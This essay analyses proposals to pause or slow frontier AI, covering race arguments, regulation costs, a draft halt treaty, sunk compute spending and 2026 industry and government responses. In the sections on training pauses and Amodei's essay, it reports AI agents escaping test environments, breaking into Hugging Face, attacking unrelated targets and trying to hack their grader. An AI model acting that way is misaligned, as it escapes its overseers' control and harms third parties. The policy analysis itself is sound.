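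If so, the United States could halt its largest training runs without conceding the contest that China says it wants to win, because American companies could still put existing models to use. But Chinese companies could build more capable models during the halt. Beijing could also change its mind, and repeated American talk of dominance gives it a reason to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that framing AI as an adversarial race between powers serves no nation's population.

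### The race as an argument against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that politicians and companies use the race as a reason to abolish safety rules, a bargain he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". There is plenty of evidence that they do. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and complained in the same document that state AI laws could weaken the economy and national security. Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style regulation.

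Abiri also found an older example in Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Facebook's size had little to do with frontier AI, which suggests that technology companies cite competition from China whenever they face regulation.

People who argue that pausing AI would help rival states may be sincere, and they may be right. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American AI would hand power to adversaries, but he also proposed rules for the industry. Biden wanted both safeguards and an American lead. The argument also does not always persuade lawmakers. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but in July the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1.

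The evidence from China is thinner. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to make companies obtain a licence before offering any generative AI, and Abiri cites scholars who link this leniency to competition. But the regulators kept the security assessments and the requirement to respect "core socialist values".

Abiri also argues that the Regulation Sacrifice fails on its own terms. It makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow companies considerably, and going faster makes the country safer. He rejects the first assumption because the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A smaller gap does make a lead less valuable, but it also means that a country that paused would lose its lead sooner, which supports the case against a pause. On the second assumption, he relies heavily on studies of environmental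 rules, which have generally had little effect on competitiveness. But car makers and power companies may be a poor guide to an industry in which a few months matter.

### What safety rules would cost

Alexander tries to quantify Abiri's second assumption. He starts from a ten-to-one American lead in computing power, which he thinks amounts to a lead of one to two years. He then considers laws such as California's SB 53, which require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results.

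He puts the cost of such tests at about $25 million, based on the budgets of two non-profits that do similar work. He expects the next leading model to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most a thousandth. People at the labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the true cost about ten times higher, or 1%. He allows another 1% for rules that campaigners may ask for next, such as outside audits. Together, these costs would reduce a lead of 10 to 1 to about 9.8 to 1.

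His assumptions also allow an estimate of the lead in months. If each tenfold difference in computing power is worth 12 to 24 months, the lead depends on the logarithm of the ratio of computing power.

| Case | American lead in computing power | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| No safety rules | 10 to 1 | 12–24 months |
| Rules add 2% to training costs | 9.8 to 1 | 11.9–23.8 months |
| Ten rules each add 10% | 3.9 to 1 | 7–14 months |
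| The United States sells China advanced chips | About 2 to 1 | 4–7 months |

On these figures, the rules would set the United States back three to six days. Alexander also considers the third case, in which he is wrong by a factor of ten and the rules multiply. That would be a serious loss, but still smaller than the loss from selling China advanced chips, an estimate he takes from a report by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. He points out that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, opposed safety rules because of China but worked to loosen the chip controls. This inconsistency is better evidence that the argument about China is one of convenience than the fact that companies profit from it.

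The 1% estimate is fragile. If a training run cost $2.5 billion instead of $25 billion, the same method would give 10%. Alexander also converts delay into money, although money cannot always buy back time. A rule that delayed every new model by a month would use up 4% of a two-year lead, 8% of a one-year lead and 17% of a six-month lead. He based his estimate of the lead on computing power, but the small performance gap that Abiri cites suggests that the lead in models may be shorter.

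Some rules might help the United States compete. Alexander notes that SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect their models from theft, which would also hinder Chinese spies, and that chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. These benefits and the small cost make a good case that laws like SB 53 would not make the United States lose the race. The same argument does not support a unilateral halt, since stopping for six months would set the country back by up to six months.

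### A draft agreement to halt

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty for a mutual halt. The institute's leaders believe that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify stopping. They estimate that if only America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted, someone else might catch up in a couple of years, so they want the agreement to cover the whole world.

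The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on its executive council. The draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |

People could go on using existing models, but the ban would apply to training well below the frontier. DeepSeek had trained R1 with about four times as much computing as the upper limit would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because methods improve every year, getting more out of the same amount of computing. For the same reason, the agreement would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide.

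Governments would verify the limits on training by locating the world's AI chips, gathering them into monitored facilities, and following new ones from the factory. Few companies can make such chips, so new ones are fairly easy to track. Intelligence agencies and police would find those already sold through sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The United States and China could also gather evidence independently, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with satellites under the ABM Treaty.

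Scher and colleagues consider this practical because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Their own limit of 10²⁴ operations is harder to police because far fewer chips can reach it. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips running at half their top speed would do so in a little over three weeks, and a hundred would take under eight months. Inspectors would therefore have to account for small groups of chips among the millions that companies have already bought.

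The ban on research would be even harder to verify, because a few people with a new idea need no special building and use little electricity. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers. A defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons.

The draft acknowledges several drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, perhaps for decades. The United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. The powers needed to enforce a halt could also help authoritarian governments, though Scher and colleagues think the present course is more dangerous in this respect. Members could impose sanctions on a country that refused to join and, as a last resort, disrupt its work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments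 to accept all this soon, so they also propose introducing the agreement in stages.

Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is tiny will find these costs absurd. Someone who accepts the 10% figure might still prefer a weaker agreement that governments would be more likely to sign. Scher and colleagues reply that regulators would not know how to make superintelligence safe either. They think the labs face a collective action problem. Musk signed the 2023 letter and founded the lab xAI the same year, and they note his explanation that others would build superintelligence without him.

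The draft would keep the halt in place until developers can build superintelligence safely, but governments would have to agree on when that was. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking American and Chinese experts what would be enough for development to resume, and predicts that for now their answers would conflict, with no clear majority. It also cites a discussion at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they would prefer a slower pace but doubted whether an international agreement was feasible.

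## How money already spent on AI affects a halt, 2023–2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed that AI development should slow down, but each wanted competitors to slow down too. By then their companies had promised hundreds of billions of dollars for chips and data centres. Those commitments might keep the work going even if the companies had no rivals.

### The scale of the spending

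At the start of 2026 Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Some of this money pays for warehouses and ordinary computing. *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, by the former Treasury official Connor Martin, cites a projection that capital spending on AI alone could reach 2.5% of American output in 2027. That would be about six times the share that the Manhattan Project took in its peak year.

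Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that the company had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Over the same period its annual revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion.

The labs rent much of their computing capacity under long contracts. In a share prospectus amended on 10 November, Anthropic listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and about half by the end of 2030.

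Most of the money AI companies have committed to compute is still unspent, but Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of its share however little its customers use. A payment that a company must make whether or not it halts research is no more relevant to that decision than money it has already spent. However, companies can renegotiate their commitments. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and three months later the company was reportedly telling investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030.

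Some of the money is borrowed. In October 2025, for example, Meta arranged a $27 billion deal with outside investors, financed mostly by debt, for one data centre site in Louisiana. The American government has put in much less. Its best-known investment is a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, acquired in August 2025 for $8.9 billion using grants it had already awarded.

Chinese spending is lower and harder to measure. Analysts at Bank of America forecast in mid-2025 that China would invest 600–700 billion yuan ($84–98 billion) in AI that year, more than half of it from the government. The state's share passes through national funds, local governments and state-owned telecoms companies, so analysts can easily miss some of it or count it twice. Announced funds may also take years to spend their money. The dollar figures probably understate what China gets, because construction and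 electricity are cheaper there.

Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on the AI story, and that those same shares make up a third of the country's wealth. These figures cannot both be right, because the whole market would then be five-sixths of American wealth, leaving very little for houses and land. A third is more plausible for shares of every kind, which would put the AI-dependent shares at about 13% of the country's wealth.

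### Installed capacity

The chips, buildings and trained staff that a lab already has make its next model cheaper, which is a sound reason to continue. This advantage is limited, because each generation of frontier models has needed far more computing than the last. OpenAI started 2025 with only about a third of the computing capacity it had at the end of the year. To stay at the frontier, a lab has to keep buying capacity, and a halt would save it that money.

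Chips that train AI models can usually run them for customers as well, whereas the army had little use for Safeguard's interceptors after closing the system. How much this would help in a halt depends on how a lab divides its computing between research and customers. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. Kahn puts its research computing at $9.7 billion, but that is hard to reconcile with its revenue of $16.3 billion and its statement that it earns more than two dollars for each dollar it spends on computing. Figures from Sacra, an investor research site, imply that all its computing cost about $8.9 billion. That would leave $6.5 billion, or nearly three quarters of the total, for research and everything else.

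A halt to training would free most of Anthropic's computing capacity. The company could sell some of it to customers, though probably not all of it at today's prices. Chips also age quickly. Companies typically write them off over about five or six years, so leaving them idle for a year wastes a good part of their working life.

### A data centre that is already paid for

Suppose a company has paid $10 billion for a data centre whose chips will last five years. Half the chips serve customers and half train new models. Each half costs $0.5 billion a year to run, or $0.1 billion if idle. Customers pay $3 billion in the first year, and each year of training adds $1 billion to the next year's revenue.

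The company could stop everything for the first year, or stop only the training and keep serving customers. In the first three rows of the table, its competitors do the same. In the last row, they keep training, some of the company's customers leave, and its revenue falls by $1 billion in the second year instead of holding steady.

| First year | Five-year revenue | Running costs | Surplus | Cost of the pause |
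|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | $25bn | $5bn | $20bn | – |
| Everything stops | $18bn | $4.2bn | $13.8bn | $6.2bn |
| Only training stops | $21bn | $4.6bn | $16.4bn | $3.6bn |
| Only training stops, rivals carry on | $17bn | $4.6bn | $12.4bn | $7.6bn |

The table omits the $10 billion spent on the building because subtracting it from every row would not change the differences between rows. A pause in training would still cost $3.6 billion if the building had cost $15 billion. The pause is expensive because of the revenue that the company expects from future models. When the company pauses alone, competitors account for more than half of the cost.

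Debt can change the result. If the company borrowed the $10 billion and repays $2.3 billion a year, stopping everything leaves it $2.5 billion short in the first year, which could bankrupt it even though the data centre would have earned a surplus over its life. If it stops only training, it ends that year $0.1 billion ahead. With no pause, it is $0.3 billion short, because training costs money now and pays off later. A lender concerned only with that year's repayment should prefer the pause in training.

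The example assumes that new models reliably bring in more revenue and that nobody wants to rent the idle chips. If either assumption is wrong, the pause in training costs less.

### Lenders and shareholders

People who buy shares in an AI company are paying for the profits they expect from future models. If the company stopped developing those models, its shares would fall and it would find it harder to raise money. This pressure to continue depends on expected profit, so it would be just as strong if the company had spent nothing on its computers.

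Anthropic says in its prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for computing, but many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, according to Sacra. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion of obligations due in the year to September 2027.

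Martin notes that AI shares fell in the week after Amodei called for a slowdown, and describes the market's reaction as a strong incentive against acting on such calls.

But Anthropic could survive a pause for some time. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. The share offering in November added most of another $81.3 billion. After the first year, its obligations average about $120 billion a year until the end of 2030, so that cash would cover them for roughly two years with no revenue, if the company had no other costs. Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing, so they would have reason to renegotiate before letting it fail.

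Outside shareholders cannot easily force Anthropic to continue its research. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters and a trust with no financial interest elects most of the directors. The directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit. Founders and staff also own shares, so control over the vote does not remove the financial temptation to continue.

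Heavy spending could make a pause attractive to AI labs. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) suggests that a pause would let overstretched labs earn back what their existing models cost, and that expensive safety standards would keep smaller competitors from catching up. The example above supports the first point, at least for a lab that is short of cash and whose rivals also pause.

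Much of the pressure from investors comes from a fear of rivals. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless it uses AI to build better AI, and that it will not slow development on its own. Investors would have less to fear from an industry-wide pause.

### Governments

A government may want AI spending to continue because it brings growth, jobs and taxes. Martin argues that any decision by the labs that hurt their business would probably affect the entire American economy. In November 2025, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, cited a report that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth. He wrote that a reversal would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards."

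Sacks's remark is the plainest statement by an American official that the investment itself rules out slowing down. He was worried about losing future growth, not about wasting money that companies had already spent. Investment adds to growth only while it is rising, so by his reasoning the country could never stop increasing AI spending, because even holding it level would remove the contribution he wanted to protect.

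Local governments have a more direct interest. Virginia's legislative auditor found in 2024 that data centres supplied up to 31% of revenue for the local governments that host them. A halt to training would remove much of the reason to build more data centres, though companies could keep using the existing ones to serve customers.

Dependence on data centres has not stopped voters from limiting them. Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) reports that ballot measures restricting data centre development succeeded in many states in November 2026. These were decisions against further building, but voters made them rather than governments, and probably thought more about electricity bills and noise than about frontier AI.

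### Leaders with decisions to defend

Executives and officials who approved the spending may also want to show that they were right. Of the four pressures, only this one is strictly a sunk cost effect, because it depends on past spending and would disappear if someone else were in charge.

Laboratory experiments on sunk costs make it plausible that past spending makes leaders more reluctant to halt AI research, but there is hardly any direct evidence of this. No head of a lab or government is known to have made Byrnes's 1945 argument that the country needed results for the money. A change of leadership would be a good test, but Altman, Amodei and Musk still run the companies whose spending they approved. The change of president in 2025 is a weak test, because most of the money was private and neither Biden nor Trump had to account for it.

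Lab leaders' calls for a slowdown are weak evidence that they aren't trying to justify their past spending, because an executive who says that AI is advancing dangerously fast admits a problem but also tells investors that the product works.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. In July its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Altman said this forced the company to pause training. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing development while it overhauled its research systems (Reuters, *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

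OpenAI paused only part of its training. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the company halted reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued. The company was also worried by tests suggesting that its next model, Astra, might have "critical" cyberattack abilities. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved staff and resources into safety. It released Astra in early September.

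Later that month, agents escaped from a test environment again. The security improvements OpenAI had made after July were not enough, and it paused training a second time (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

Anthropic also delayed training a new frontier model by more than a month to make its models harder to steal. It disclosed the delay in its prospectus and warned investors that such measures could slow it down compared with competitors (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026).

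These decisions show that a lab with enormous bills can stop training, at least briefly. Both companies acted alone while their rivals carried on. But they kept serving customers, as in the cheapest kind of pause in the example, and they had commercial reasons to stop. A lab may lose customers if its agents attack other firms, and it loses its main asset if its model is stolen. Neither company has published what its pause cost, and neither gave up a model for good.

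### The delayed share offerings

In mid-September several outlets reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had put off selling shares to the public because of safety. ChinaTechNews (2026), for instance, attributed the delays to "AI safety issues". This was partly true of OpenAI, but there is no good evidence that it was true of Anthropic.

Altman told Fortune on 11 September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because "given everything happening with safety, right now would be an ill-advised moment". Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, adds that the company had reportedly been leaning towards a 2027 listing since June. The offering by Musk's SpaceX was a major consideration then, as its shares had jumped and quickly tumbled, and the wider market was unsettled. OpenAI therefore already had a financial reason to wait, though safety may have decided the matter.

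Anthropic's IPO timetable slipped too. On 5 September, a week before Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, Gulf Times' *Anthropic IPO launch said to shift towards mid-October* (2026) carried a report that the company would start marketing its shares in mid-October at the earliest and list just before the midterm elections. The listing date then moved past the elections. In early November investors were worried about the price, the company's losses, a sharp fall in technology shares and the political backlash against data centres.

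Anthropic still went ahead, at most a few weeks late. It listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when American indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

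Chinese state media disputed the motive for the slowdown calls more than the delays. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) noted that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion, and that the company was signing computing contracts, including $45 billion with Nscale and $35 billion with Lambda. One Chinese analyst told the newspaper that Anthropic could use the slowdown to present weaker revenue growth as "responsible leadership".

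The facts about the contracts are right, and Anthropic's growth did weaken, to 45% over the third quarter. But Amodei had asked for everyone to slow down together, and a company can sincerely want that while it prepares for the others to refuse. Anthropic had also raised the idea in June, days after it filed confidentially to go public (Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026)). AI shares fell after the September essay, which is evidence against the cynical view that Anthropic timed these calls to help its offering. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down how much Anthropic would give up for safety, so the company does not seem to have used safety as an excuse for slower growth.

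Global Times also has an interest here, because it is a Communist Party newspaper and Amodei's plan included tighter limits on selling chips to China.

### Whether spending has changed a state's decision

There is only weak evidence that past AI spending, apart from rivalry, has changed a state's decision. Most of it consists of arguments by officials and commentators, and very little of observed decisions. Sacks said that the country could not afford to go backwards, but when Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, he cited competition with China. He might have rejected it for the sake of the economy alone, but nobody can tell because both reasons favored rejecting it.

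The Trump administration's decisions to let Nvidia sell chips to China are a more useful case, because commercial interests favored the sales while rivalry with China weighed against them. The administration negotiated a 15% share of H20 revenue for the government, and Trump announced a 25% share for the H200. This suggests that commercial interests can outweigh rivalry in Washington. However, supporters also made a strategic argument for the sales, and the money at stake was future revenue rather than money already spent. The decisions also concerned exports rather than a halt to research.

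Another test would be how officials react to a sharp fall in AI shares when there is no news about China. Those mainly protecting the economy should become more anxious to keep the spending going, while those mainly worried about China should not change their minds. Technology shares fell sharply in November 2026, but straight after elections in which voters turned against data centres, so any change in policy would be hard to interpret.

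Even less is known about China. Its government has put a larger share of public money into AI than the American government has, so its officials have more past spending to defend. They decide in private, and no published record shows them weighing that spending against a halt.

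## The call for a coordinated slowdown and the replies of governments, 2026

In 2026 many of the people who build frontier AI said they wanted a way to slow its development, but hardly any proposed that their own company go first. American officials replied that China would not stop. In December a senior Chinese adviser said development had to come first. There is no public record that the United States ever offered China a mutual slowdown.

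In June, Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* for having the option of a coordinated pause, but it offered to slow down only if its competitors verifiably did the same.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of several labs made a narrower request on 28 July, soon after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*).

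Automated AI development means AI doing the research that produces the next generation of AI. The request therefore covers only part of the field. It sets no date, speed or condition for using the tools, so the government could grant it in full without slowing anyone down.

This allowed people with quite different views to sign. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world might never need. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon.

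The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly half (533) worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Nolan reported more than 1,200 signatories by the next day, and the total later passed 1,300. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The list is not a poll of researchers, because recruiters, salespeople and a content producer also signed.

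### What the signatories gave as reasons

Seventy of the signatories left public comments, which the table sorts by reason. The counts are approximate because some comments give more than one reason, others give none of those listed, and a few are hard to classify.

| Reason | Comments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between companies | 12 | Jon Wolverton (Google): competition makes labs minimize their work on catastrophic risks |
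| Competition between states | 7 | Alex Zhao (OpenAI): an arms race with China is a much larger threat than rivalry between American labs |
| No tools yet for slowing down | 16 | Saul Reynolds-Haertle (Anthropic): "Right now we have no way to do that." |
| Fear of concentrated power | 5 | Luke Drago (Thinking Machines): many proposals for a pause would leave AI in a few hands |

About 50 of the 70 comments do not mention a race or competition. Many of these say that AI is advancing too fast for safety research or society to keep up, while others ask for international cooperation, regulation or caution. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that models did more of the work every month and had greatly sped up progress. An anonymous colleague wrote that people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control in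 two years or in four.

Only three comments name China, although rivalry with China was the main subject of the American government's replies. Only Zhao's presents the country as a danger. Michael Thiessen of Google wrote that China had shown a desire to collaborate on safety and that the United States should work with it. Jeff Klingner, also of Google, hoped that people in both countries would discover that they all wanted to slow down.

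Klingner and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, both hoped the statement would create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. In an assurance game this can change what people do, because a lab that privately wants to stop may keep racing only because it doubts its rivals would stop too. Seeing its rivals' chief scientists on the same list should make it more confident that they would.

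Signing the call did not commit anyone to act, and some signatories had attached conditions that would be difficult to meet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to "maintain its edge in AI" and not to slow down while its competitors advanced, but Luke Bennett of Anthropic thought there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down".

Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his support "a bit of a conflicted endorsement", because he feared that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves and worried about how governments might use such a powerful technology. Brandon Houghton, also of OpenAI, warned that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced AI into private systems, where few people could use it and no outsider could examine it.

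Ullas Gargi of Meta suggested the treaty that protected the ozone layer as a model. It succeeded partly because manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, whereas AI labs have no harmless substitute for more capable models. Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic linked to a long essay he had published in March, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

The comments show what some insiders think, but not how common their views are, because people who wanted a slowdown were more likely to sign, and those with strong feelings were more likely to comment. Named employees may also have been careful about criticizing their employers, though Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics".

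### A resignation and two warnings

On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", and raised serious safety questions that it had not resolved (Axios). Around the same time, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that AI agents could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, and that a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act". Ball had helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan the year before and was not a habitual opponent of rapid development.

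Jacob Coxon left Anthropic the same week, after three years there. He had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. His posts accusing the labs of gambling with people's lives reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He told Mills (2026) in an interview for *Scoop*, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave, a few weeks before the company listed its shares. This is a costly signal of the kind Fearon described, since someone who did not believe the warning would have had little reason to give up the equity. It is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but little evidence of whether he was right. The reply from Evan Hubinger, a former colleague who leads alignment research at Anthropic and stayed, is more informative on that question. He said that Coxon was correct and that the company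 had no plan yet (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published the best-known case for slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them.

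That incident did little damage. But Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He has access to unreleased models, but he does not show how he arrived at this timeline.

Amodei still thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense. The models of that time could not deceive people or act on their own to any serious degree, so studying their dangers would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. The models of 2026 did misbehave in ways that researchers could examine, and he believed that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the danger. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a whole day to say hello. Slower AI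 progress would also give these institutions time to act.

The plan has three steps. First, each lab gives outside evaluators access like that of an employee, so they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Government supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Second, labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

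Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, letting outsiders watch how it worked, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. It had not agreed to work more slowly. Outside evaluation was still useful, because competitors who want to slow down together need a way to check on one another. But evaluators can confirm that a lab is following its own safety rules without showing that it has slowed down.

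### What a slowdown would cost the leader

Amodei wanted to slow down without giving up the American lead. If Chinese labs keep their present pace, delaying a given level of capability by a year shortens that lead by a year. Scott Alexander put the lead at one to two years, so Amodei's extra year would use up half to all of it, and a two-year delay would eliminate it. If the lead is only six months, a one-year delay would put the United States six months behind.

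A halt would shrink the American lead by less if Chinese labs depend on copying American ones. If Chinese labs moved at half their usual speed once American labs stopped, as *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes, a year's halt would shorten the lead by six months.

Amodei combined pacing with tight export controls because the controls slow down China, the follower in the race. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, describes the third step as seeking coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". To China, this could look like an offer to keep it permanently in second place.

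In the first section's assurance game, a mutual halt was worth 3 to each state and a mutual race was worth 2. If a halt that left China behind were worth only 1.8 to Beijing, it would prefer a mutual race even with perfect verification. The United States could make the halt more attractive by relaxing the controls or sharing some benefits of AI, but it would then lose part of the lead Amodei wants to keep.

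### The reply from Washington

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause four days before Amodei's essay appeared. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said. If China pulled ahead in AI, he added, "then nothing else matters" (Axios).

Bessent had a sound reason to reject a pause if China was certain to continue. But he treated China's decision as fixed, although the signatories were asking for tools that might change it. They had also asked for an international effort, and many of them had already made his point that America could not stop alone.

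Trump responded to Amodei's essay with a series of social media posts about winning the race. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) approved of Trump's response. The objection that the plan helps China is a fair one to its second step if the third never happens, because democratic labs would then be limiting themselves while Chinese labs continued.

Despite opposition from others in Washington, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, supported "Pacing the Frontier" in early August and called for mandatory rules on AI in national security, infrastructure and biology (Gottheimer's office's *STATEMENT*). He also wanted America to lead in AI and apparently thought the two aims were compatible. The government did not adopt mandatory rules.

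### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. On the same day he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the title does not mean that the accord is only about AI far more capable than people. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of controls that a company should have.

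| Layer | Who is responsible | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company, during training and deployment | Monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, and ensure that they do not break into other systems |
| 2 | An internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
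| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the others and ensure that the company fixes any problems |

If a model in training breaks into another company's computers, the first layer should detect it. If the first layer fails, the second and third should find out why. The board committee should then make sure the company repairs the fault. After that, the company can resume training as fast as it likes. The accord does not require it to wait for its competitors, and does not rule out any level of capability as too dangerous to build.

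The fourth layer addresses a real weakness, since an internal team is of little use if executives can ignore it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models started breaking into other organizations' computers (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Directors who receive the warnings themselves may take them more seriously, though they also have a duty to the company and its shareholders.

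The accord has no penalties for violations. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The text mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

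The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. This could help with the second step of Amodei's plan, because competitors have to talk before they can slow down together. But a voluntary accord cannot change antitrust law, which Stephanie Chan of Google had named in her July comment as one of the obstacles. Executives who agreed on a common pace at these meetings might still face a lawsuit.

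The accord gives the government an answer to people who want safer AI, and it doesn't slow development. It may make individual companies more careful, but it doesn't address the fear of falling behind, which Coxon thought was making them careless.

### Talks with China

American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up anything it was known to want, and the agreement included no means of verification.

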